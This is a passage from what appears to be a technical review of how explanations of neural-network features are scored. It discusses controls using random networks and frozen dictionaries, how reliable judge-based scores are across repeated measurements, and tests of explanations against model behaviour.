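A random network can have a feature for "record" because the word always enters the network as the same vector, and random layers preserve much of that pattern, while noise destroys it. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

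Some high scores in the random network are also suspicious because the explanation doesn't match the printed examples. For one feature, all five printed examples have a word containing "unted", such as "undaunted" and "headhunted". The explanation is about the token "ol" at the ends of words, yet it scores 0.926. The explanation may be based on examples that the paper doesn't print. Or the judge may have accepted any marked word ending, since random marks often fall on whole words.

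### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and instead restricted learning in part of the dictionary. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder computes each feature's activation, and the decoder stores its direction. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on a layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions. The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

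These are the results for the BatchTopK design. Probing measures how well the single best feature detects a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features alters one fact in the model's output without altering others.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
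| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A detection test on 200 features per dictionary, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, gave an accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match trained dictionaries. Their headline figures use whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline comes close to the trained dictionaries on all of them. Trained dictionaries did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, even with only three training runs per condition. But the differences are small considering how much in the baselines is left to chance.

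The detection result is also less surprising than it looks, because a detection score depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and both frozen-decoder baselines let the encoder learn. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test, and the score did fall in that baseline, with only about 30 per cent of features scoring above 0.7.

The soft-frozen directions aren't purely random either, because a cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets training supply up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length. But that trained portion doesn't explain the other results. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves about 10 per cent to training, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

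Negative controls also show what a useless dictionary can score. In a test on Llama 3 8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and scored 0.500 on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained dictionary. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so a dictionary that changes nothing can get about 0.5. Without the control, 0.527 would look middling, but it is close to the floor.

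### What the similar scores mean

Heap and colleagues' result may show that the scores are insensitive to learning. It may also show that some features of untrained networks are interpretable and that their high scores are therefore correct. A person who reads the description "the word 'record'" can predict when that feature will be active, even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, noting that even a random network performs a basic computation by preserving the structure of its input.

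Three experiments would help to decide between these explanations:

- Have people predict the activations of features from untrained networks. If they do about as well as the model judge, the features really are predictable. If they do much worse, the judge's scores are too high.
- Shuffle the explanations of those features. If the high scores are correct, they should disappear.
- Compare trained and untrained features with the same token entropy. If the trained ones score higher where entropy is high, the score does respond to learning, and single-token features were hiding this in the average.

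The existing evidence mostly suggests that the high scores are correct. Features of the noise version scored at chance, so the judge wasn't giving every feature a high score. In the random networks, scores fell as entropy rose, whereas the trained network had some features with both high entropy and high scores. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where sparse autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork depends on the arrangement of several pieces, while a single word of text already carries meaning.

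A high average score is therefore reasonable evidence that a judge can predict the features, but poor evidence that the dictionary has found what the network learned. To support the second claim, a study should report how much the score differs from the score for an untrained network, preferably for features that respond to more than one token.

### Units with a known meaning

Positive controls need units whose correct explanation nobody disputes. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. The ones most like features are 140 artificial units that each respond to one concept, such as plants and botany, and 60 that respond to either of two concepts. Each unit is a language model, Vicuna-13B, instructed to answer 1 if a word is associated with the concept and 0 if not. The probability it gives to 1 serves as the activation.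 The activation averaged 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for words linked to other concepts, so the units mostly behave as described.

Schwettmann and colleagues designed the functions to test explainers, and the best explainer failed to describe 48 per cent of them adequately. A team can also use the functions to test a score, by giving the judge the correct description of each unit and a deliberately flawed one.

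The flaws need to be chosen carefully because some lower the score less than others. In FIND's own test, a judge reads a description and picks the matching example from three, only one of which comes from the right function. Suppose a unit responds to plants and to winter sports, but the description mentions only plants. If half of the correct examples are about winter sports, and the judge guesses on those but gets the plant examples right, it will be right ½ + ½ × ⅓ = 67 per cent of the time. An omission that affects fewer examples lowers the score less. For example, one function returns the capital of any country outside Asia, and a description that leaves out the exception fails only on Asian countries. Model-written descriptions often missed local details of this kind.

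Korznikov and colleagues ran a positive control on the dictionary itself, testing whether sparse autoencoders could recover known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, summed about 20 at a time to make artificial activations, and trained sparse autoencoders with exactly 3,200 features. When all directions were equally common, three of four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but one of these, BatchTopK, recovered only three directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Another design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent, so the task was solvable. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right directions. The experiment can't test explanations because random directions have no meaning to explain.

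When a real unit's meaning is unknown, researchers can still control which concept appears in the input. *CoSy* (2024) does this for image models by generating pictures from the explanation and comparing the unit's activations on them with its activations on random photographs. One score is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a random photograph does. *LINE* (2026), a method for explaining units, uses this benchmark but also generates pictures when searching for explanations, so quirks that image generators share could raise its score.

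Scoring with generated pictures can reveal that an explanation is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs and cats, which appear in 5 per cent of the random photographs. If ties count as half, the explanation "dogs and cats" scores 0.95 + 0.05/2 = 0.975. "Dogs" gets the same score because every generated dog activates the unit. "Animals" scores 0.725 if half of its pictures show dogs or cats.

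### Changing the labels on purpose

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* develops a general test for this kind of bias. Its first example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the explanation. Precision is the share of images fitting the explanation that activate the unit.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
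|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall alone wouldn't distinguish "pet" from "animal". Crowd studies that show only the most activating images have this weakness. With precision alone, "dog", "cat" and "pet" would all get perfect scores. Only "pet" gets the top score on intersection over union, the measure from Network Dissection.

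The general test corrupts a unit's known labels in two ways. Deleting half of the labels at random imitates an explanation that is too narrow. Adding as many wrong labels as there are right ones imitates an explanation that is too broad. A measure passes if both changes lower the score by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units.

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs, and the correct labels match these exactly:

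| Measure | Correct labels | Half deleted | Number doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The row for balanced accuracy matters most for language models, because detection and fuzzing use this measure or something close to it. Balanced accuracy hardly changes when the labels double, since the 100 wrong labels cover only 0.1 per cent of the inactive inputs. In a detection test, a judge might accept all 100 activating passages and one of 100 random ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.995. If the feature is active on 0.1 per cent of passages in ordinary text, the judge will accept about ten inactive passages for every active one, a precision of only 9 per cent. A team that reports balanced accuracy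 should therefore also estimate precision at the feature's natural frequency.

Five of the study's 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when half of the sample came from the most activating inputs and half was random, the mixture OpenAI used for simulation. If 0.1 per cent of inputs are mislabelled, a random sample of 25 will contain none of them 97.5 per cent of the time.

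The five passing measures also did best at ranking correct explanations above incorrect ones for units with known meanings, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, correlation averaged 0.88 and recall averaged 0.67. Passing the label tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, for example, even though it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

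### Telling a bad explanation from a bad feature

Even a sound measure doesn't show whether a low score is the fault of the explanation or the feature. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, address this with several scores for each feature. Three of them concern what activates it:

- Clarity: a language model writes passages from the explanation, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more than random passages do.
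- Responsiveness: a model rates natural passages with different activations, and the researchers check whether those that fit the explanation have higher activations.
- Purity: the same ratings show whether unrelated passages also activate the feature strongly. Puri and colleagues measure this by average precision, which combines precision and recall over all activation thresholds.

A fourth score, faithfulness, concerns the feature's effect on the model's output.

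One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". Passages about leather belts don't activate it, so clarity is low. The natural passages that activate it contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high. This pattern suggests that the feature is coherent but its explanation is imprecise. Another feature's explanation captures its main concept, but unrelated passages also activate the feature, so purity is low. Puri and colleagues take this as a sign of polysemanticity.

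Clarity is |2w − 1|, where w is the share of pairs in which the written passage activates the feature more than the random one. Suppose one in ten passages written for "belt" uses the expression, and the feature is zero on everything else. If ties count as half, w is 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55 and clarity is 0.10. The printed formula counts ties as 0, so a feature that stayed at zero on every passage would have w = 0 and a perfect clarity of 1. Puri and colleagues found low clarity for many sparse autoencoder features, so they presumably handled ties differently.

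Low purity can come from a poor explanation as well as from the feature itself. If a feature responds to all pets and its explanation is "dogs", every passage about cats will lower its purity. Average purity was 0.35 with explanations from Llama 3.2 1b and 0.73 with explanations from GPT-4o. Before calling a feature polysemantic, a team should give a strong explainer the passages that lowered its purity and ask for a new explanation. If one theme covers them all, the old explanation was too narrow, but if the explainer can only list unrelated topics, the feature probably has several meanings.

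Separate scores can also change a comparison. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Puri and colleagues report these averages:

| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Neurons score higher than dictionary features on clarity but lower on the other two measures. Puri and colleagues suggest that dictionary features respond to more specific things, which are harder to describe precisely. These scores depend on the judgments of GPT-4o mini, which they compared with GPT-4o's but not with people's. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 79 per cent of the passages that GPT-4o had rated as clearly expressing the concept.

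### The smallest useful set of controls

A protocol for written explanations needs at least the first two of these controls, run with the same explainer, judge and kind of items as the main measurement. Whether it also needs the other two depends on the claim.

1. Shuffled explanations. The score should fall to about chance, as it did for the judges in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*.
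2. Units with known meanings, each with a correct explanation, one that is too narrow and one that is too broad. The correct explanation should score clearly higher than the other two.
3. An untrained copy of the network with its own dictionary, if the claim is about what the network has learned. The team should report both scores and the difference between them, with single-token features shown separately.
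4. A dictionary with a frozen encoder, trained on the same network, if the claim is that dictionary training finds more interpretable features.

The computing required is modest. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one graphics processor for each version of their largest model and about one hour for each version of their smallest. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours per dictionary. They advise training several copies from different random starting points, because a gap between a dictionary and its control means little if it varies from one training run to the next.

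## Repeating the measurement to see whether the score holds

A score that passes its controls may still change when researchers repeat the measurement, for example with a new random sample of passages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested this for scores from language-model judges.

### Four choices, varied one at a time

They scored features from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. In each experiment they changed one part of the protocol:

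| Part of the protocol | Versions |
|---|---|
| Text source | The Pile (the dictionaries' training text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia, computer code |
| Random draw | Five draws of 10 passages from the feature's 100 most activating |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Wording | The original explanation and three paraphrases |

Most experiments covered about 250 features. Gemini Flash was always the judge, and each detection score normally used 20 passages, half of which activated the feature. For comparison, the researchers also scored three sparse autoencoder designs, holding everything else fixed.

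### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features:

intraclass correlation = between-feature variance/(between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

The within-feature variance is how much one feature's score varies between repeats. If the between-feature variance is 0.04 and the within-feature variance is 0.06, the intraclass correlation coefficient is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.06) = 0.40. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) classifies values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. On that scale 0.40 is poor, since more than half of the variation is between repeats of the same feature rather than between features.

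In the results below, the first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text source | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

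Rewording an explanation changed the scores little, except in fuzzing, but drawing new passages changed them a lot on every metric. The judge read the same passages for all four wordings, so a feature that happened to get easy passages kept that advantage each time, and the coefficient included that luck in the lasting differences between features. A simulation score that depended mostly on the passages would change little with rewording and a lot with new passages, which is the pattern in the table.

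In all five draws, the explainer described one feature in nearly the same words, as algebraic equations and variable assignments. The feature's simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparing explanations can't reveal unstable scores, and that the noise probably comes from the passages used for scoring.

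Fuzzing did badly in every row, but its average scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, and guessing would score 0.5. If a judge hardly does better than chance on any feature, the differences between features' scores are mostly noise and are unlikely to recur when the measurement is repeated. Paulo and colleagues got much higher fuzzing scores, so the result is good evidence against this version of fuzzing and weaker evidence against fuzzing in general.

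### Small errors can give a low coefficient

Koo and Li point out that a low coefficient can also mean that the things measured hardly differ. This seems to explain much of the low coefficient for detection. On Pythia, the detection scores within a draw had a standard deviation of about 0.056. Together with the coefficient of 0.178, this implies a standard deviation of only about 0.024 for the features' true scores and about 0.05 for the random error.

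An error of 0.05 is small. With ten activating and ten non-activating passages, it equals one changed answer from the judge. If the features had ranged from very clear to meaningless, with true scores spread by 0.10 instead of 0.024, the same error would have given a coefficient of 0.80, which counts as good. The low value therefore shows that 20 passages can't separate these features from one another, though detection might still separate a good feature from a bad one.

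Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, say that whether an intraclass correlation coefficient is high enough depends on what the measurement is for. A team that reports the coefficient should also report the random error in the units of the score.

### A shift shared by all the features

The near-zero values for simulation have a further cause. These are the average simulation scores in each draw:

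| Model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

If the program had drawn passages independently for each feature, chance differences would mostly cancel out, and averages over this many features would typically vary by only about 0.02. The averages also wouldn't rise and fall together in two unrelated models. Something about each draw must have raised or lowered the scores of nearly all features at once. The program may have used the same random seed for every feature, and so picked passages of the same ranks in the same order. Purity shows a similar pattern.

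Liljequist and colleagues show that the version of the coefficient used here for draws is misleading when a repeat shifts all scores together, because the shift lowers the coefficient and can make it negative. We can estimate the coefficient without the shift from the published averages and standard deviations. For simulation on Pythia, it rises from −0.02 to about 0.12. This is still poor, so the main finding holds, but van der Ben and colleagues go too far when they describe the negative values as "less consistent than chance".

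The shift matters more for comparisons between papers. Two teams could study the same dictionary with the same models and report average simulation scores of 0.52 and −0.12 because they used different seeds. Comparing two dictionaries within one study is safer if both get the same draws, since the shift should then affect both similarly.

### Steady averages and unstable rankings

Average detection scores hardly changed between draws, staying between 0.611 and 0.629 on Pythia. An average can stay steady while the ranking of the features changes. If three features score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in one draw and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 in the next, the average is 0.6 both times, even though a different feature ranks first. This doesn't matter when comparing whole dictionaries, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to pick the ten most interpretable features and study them by hand.

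Top-k overlap measures how far two repeats agree on the highest-scoring features. It takes the k highest-scoring features from each repeat and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. If two top tens share one feature, the overlap is 1/19, or 0.053. With N features, the overlap expected by chance is about k/(2N − k), which is 0.020 for the top ten of 250. Van der Ben and colleagues report the ratio of observed overlap to chance overlap, called lift, which would be about 2.6 here.

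Converting their figures for Pythia back into features gives roughly these numbers in common between two top tens, where chance alone would give about 0.4:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text source | less than 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Random draw | less than 1 | 1 | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Explainer | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Wording | 7 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

For explainers, the intraclass correlation of the detection score was 0.75, yet the two top-ten lists shared only one feature. Ties are a likely reason. A detection score based on 20 yes-or-no answers moves in steps of 0.05, so dozens of features can have the same score, and which of them make the top ten is then nearly arbitrary. Using more passages per feature would break the ties.

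As a routine check, the researchers recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws and treating the results with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2. The lift threshold is too lenient. With 250 features, two top-ten lists pass if they share one feature, and few people would call a list reliable if nine of its ten entries changed. The number of shared features is easier to judge than the lift and takes no more work to report.

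### Averaging over repeats

The standard remedy for random error is to repeat the measurement and average. If the repeats are equivalent, averaging m of them divides the within-feature variance by m and leaves the between-feature variance alone. In the earlier example, five repeats reduce 0.06 to 0.012, and the coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.04/0.052 = 0.77. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result from the coefficient r alone:

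coefficient of the average = m × r/(1 + (m − 1) × r)

For detection on Pythia, r is 0.178, and reaching 0.75 takes about 14 draws:

14 × 0.178/(1 + 13 × 0.178) = 0.75

The 95 per cent interval for r runs from 0.126 to 0.232, so the number of draws needed could be anywhere from 10 to 21. On Apertus, where r is 0.071, it is about 40. If r is zero, no number of draws is enough, because the averages would all approach the same value and leave nothing to rank. For simulation on Pythia, a rough estimate of r after removing the shared shift is 0.12, which would imply about 22 draws.

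The five draws on Pythia took 5,970 calls to language models and about six hours for all four metrics, so 14 draws would take about 17 hours. Each draw takes ten passages from the same pool of 100, so 14 draws would use many passages more than once. To reduce computation, a team could write one explanation and test it on all 100 passages and an equal number of non-activating ones. This assumes that most of the error comes from the scoring passages, as it did for the algebra feature. If the explanations also vary, the team should average over several of them, and the result then describes the explainer's typical performance on the feature instead of the quality of one explanation.

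The same formula can roughly estimate the coefficient for other protocols, if their passages are equivalent to these. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages, ten times as many, which would raise the coefficient from 0.178 to 0.68. Many studies use far fewer. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) scores each feature on 14 passages, the default in SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders. For 14, the formula predicts a coefficient of 0.13, so such scores are too noisy for choosing individual features.

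### Protocol choices compared with dictionary design

Van der Ben and colleagues also ran a variance decomposition, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. Their appendix gives these percentages:

| Metric and model | Text source | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Dictionary design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Detection, Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
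| Simulation, Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection, Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

They conclude that the four protocol choices together outweigh the design of the dictionary on every metric and both models. (The main text gives somewhat different percentages, such as 59 instead of 50 for the draw in the first row, but the conclusion is the same.)

The table supports this less strongly than it seems to. Each row adds up to about 100, which leaves no share for differences between the features themselves, so the percentages can't be shares of all the variation. The comparison also seems to treat design differently from the other sources. Changing the text or the draw keeps the same features, so changes in each feature's score can count, but different dictionaries have different features, so only their average scores can be compared. On Pythia, average detection scores differed by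 up to 0.033 between text sources and by up to 0.021 between designs, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1 rather than 60 to 1.

On Apertus, BatchTopK averaged 0.700 on detection and Matryoshka 0.619. That gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, although the main text describes all the design effects on this model as small. But BatchTopK averaged 0.617 in the explainer experiment, apparently with the same dictionary, text source, explainer and judge. An undocumented difference between two experiments in the same paper thus changed the average as much as a change of design did. A gap of this size between two papers is therefore poor evidence that one dictionary is better, and this comparison supports that practical warning better than the decomposition does.

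### Which changes should leave the score alone

Drawing a new random sample from the same text, or paraphrasing without changing the meaning, should not change a feature's score by more than random error. If either does, the protocol is faulty.

A different explainer may legitimately change the score, since a better explanation should score higher. But two explainers of similar ability should put the features in roughly the same order, and so should two judges of similar ability. The study did not vary the judge, but when Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the judge, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the kind of dictionary. This suggests that the two judges order features similarly, but one could still give higher scores overall, so researchers shouldn't mix scores from two judges in one comparison.

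A feature's score can change with the text source. One Pythia feature got explanations about descriptions of products or technical material on the Pile, C4 and code, with simulation scores of 0.74 to 0.81. On Wikipedia, its explanation was "Disclosures, revelations, or directives" and its score was 0.44. The feature may really behave differently on Wikipedia. However, Van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialised features can't fully account for such differences, because scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

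However, changing the text source also changes the passages. On Pythia, the detection coefficient was 0.15 across text sources and 0.18 across draws from a single source, so new passages alone could account for nearly all of the disagreement. On Apertus, detection was more consistent across four text sources (0.41) than across draws from one (0.07). Some other difference between the two experiments must explain this result, and they did choose passages differently. One used each feature's ten strongest passages, and the other drew from the top 100. To isolate the effect of the text, a team should make several draws from every source and check whether scores differ more between sources than within them.

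The study covered only one layer per model, and its main dictionaries had 16,384 and 65,536 features, far fewer than the largest in use. The researchers don't claim that the results hold for other judges, layers or designs. Retraining the dictionary is a separate problem because it changes many of the features.

Explanations need their own stability check. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes one for methods that label neurons. The check resamples the inputs with replacement many times, labels the neuron again each time, and reports how often each label comes up. The label "bird" is stable if it comes up in 95 of 100 resamples, but not if it comes up in 55 and "branch" comes up in the other 45.

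A stable score does not replace this check. On the four text sources, one Apertus feature got explanations about headings and introductions, physical descriptions, the attribution of statements, and assembly code. The explanations share no obvious theme, yet their simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82.

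## Checking that the score says something about the network's behaviour

Each of the four explanations of the Apertus feature scored well on its own text, but they can't all describe the feature in general. Even an explanation that holds for every kind of text may cover only what activates a feature, not how the feature affects the network's output. Anyone who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour needs to test for both problems.

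### One neuron with several meanings

The strongest examples come from the extreme end of whatever text the researchers happened to use. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading this can be. BERT is a language model from Google that can turn a sentence into a list of 768 activations. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through it and looked at the ten that most activated a given neuron in each source. For neuron 221, three of the sources suggested three different meanings:

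| Source | What the strongest examples share |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | They begin with a date |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

To see how common this is, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set held the strongest examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of strongest examples for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the random draws. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. This average is rough because the published counts cover only 25 sets for neurons and annotators could list several patterns per set.

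In BERT, the strongest examples for a random direction shared a clear theme as often as those for a neuron did, so a clear theme is poor evidence that the network uses the direction to represent something. This undermines scores that only check whether the strongest examples belong together. The problem may be less severe in image networks, where Bau and colleagues found that random directions matched far fewer concepts than the original units.

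Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction often resemble each other only because they are neighbours. The four sources also occupy different regions of the space, so a different cluster is furthest out in each source. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns, with one annotator reporting 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

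Some directions did keep a meaning across sources. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group, which would happen by chance 1.7 per cent of the time. Within a single source, 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of neurons and tokens passed. Only 1.9 per cent passed in all four sources, but chance would produce far fewer, since a pair would have to pass four times by coincidence. Because the check uses the whole range of activations, it can help to distinguish a meaning that a feature keeps across sources from the theme of one collection.

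### Errors in both directions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the explanations that OpenAI had published for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6 per cent with the best explanations, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

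They tested for explanations that were too broad by having a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. The neuron activated on 64 per cent of them, which is the precision. They tested for explanations that were too narrow by collecting text that activated the neuron and checking whether the activating words fitted the explanation. Only half did, which is the recall. For example, the neuron explained as "years, specifically four-digit years" activated on 1959 but not on 2003, and it also activated in a sentence about revamping a website.

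The explanations contained some information, since their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56 and fell to zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. But F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so among these top-scoring explanations, a higher simulation score was no guide to accuracy. This doesn't show that simulation scores are worthless in general, because their narrow range here, from 0.8 to 1, would weaken any correlation. The test is also strict, since it counts any activation above zero, so missing a weak response lowers F1 as much as missing a strong one.

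Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons play the role their explanations suggest. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run it on the same sentence with the year 2000, record a neuron's activation, and insert that value into the run with 2023. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the model does not rely on that neuron alone for the year in this task.

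They found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in this way, so they also swapped groups of neurons. They studied numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which account for 27 per cent of the published explanations. On most tasks, though not those involving numbers, neurons chosen for their high-scoring explanations of the concept had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random.

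Neurons whose activation closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of these accounted for 80 per cent of the total effect. Influential neurons therefore existed, but selecting neurons by explanation score had missed them. The comparison somewhat favours the tracking method, because that method chose neurons by their activations on the test inputs.

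Interventions can be misleading too. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that swapping activations along directions found by a search can produce interpretability illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. The dispute is less relevant to Huang's experiment, which swapped whole neurons, but it is a reason to run controls on interventions as well as explanations.

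### Changing the input

A simpler intervention changes the input and leaves the network unchanged. In the occlusion experiment described earlier, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two copies of a photograph, each partly covered by a square, and asked which copy activates a unit more. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other.

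The kind of reference image made almost no difference to accuracy. The experiment had 50 people in each of five conditions: synthetic images, natural photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, and no references. Accuracy was 66 or 67 per cent with every kind of reference, compared with 60 per cent without any. The blurred photographs didn't help more than the others, even though they showed people where to look. Two of the researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

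These scores are much lower than in Borowski and colleagues' experiment with the same network, where people chose between two different photographs. After correcting for lucky guesses, people with natural references knew the answer to 84 per cent of those questions but only about 34 per cent of the occlusion questions. They could have reached 20 per cent on the occlusion questions without any references. Recognising the right kind of photograph therefore seems much easier than knowing which part of it drives the activation.

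Some of the gap arises because the two squares in some pairs had similar effects on the unit, and people tended to do better when the effects differed more. A square of fixed size may also cover the important part imperfectly. Occlusion only tests what makes a unit respond. To learn how the response affects later parts of the network, researchers have to change the activation directly.

### Changing the activation

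Paulo and colleagues use intervention scoring to check that a score reflects the network's behaviour. They raise a feature's activation while a language model is writing. An explainer sees which tokens became more likely and describes the effect, for example as "numbers". A judge then reads a short continuation and assigns a probability to that explanation. The score is the average rise in the logarithm of this probability when the judge reads text written with the feature raised instead of normal text. If the probability is 0.005 after normal text and 0.02 after the altered text, the score is ln(0.02/0.005), or about 1.39.

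A strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same output whatever the prompt, which would make almost any feature easy to explain. The researchers therefore adjust the intervention until it changes the model's next-token predictions by a fixed amount. At equal strength, features from a trained dictionary scored higher than features from a random one, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones.

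In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Fuzzing tested an explanation of what activates each feature, while intervention scoring tested a separate explanation of the feature's effect. The correlation therefore doesn't show how well an explanation of a feature's inputs predicts its effects, but it suggests that some features are easier to understand through their effects than through their inputs. For example, one feature in that layer makes the model produce words about reputation, but the explanation of what activates it had a detection score of only 0.6.

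In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the usual explanations, written from activating text, with two kinds of output-based explanation. One kind comes from multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The other comes from amplifying the feature and recording which tokens' scores change most. One of their features activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Only the two facts together suggest that it represents things like trade wars and bidding wars.

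They put about 12,000 features and neurons from four models through two tests:

- Input test: a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The explanation passes if the average activation is higher for the sentences that should activate it.
- Output test: the model under study writes text with the feature amplified, and again with each of two random features amplified. A judge has to pick the text that matches the explanation, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

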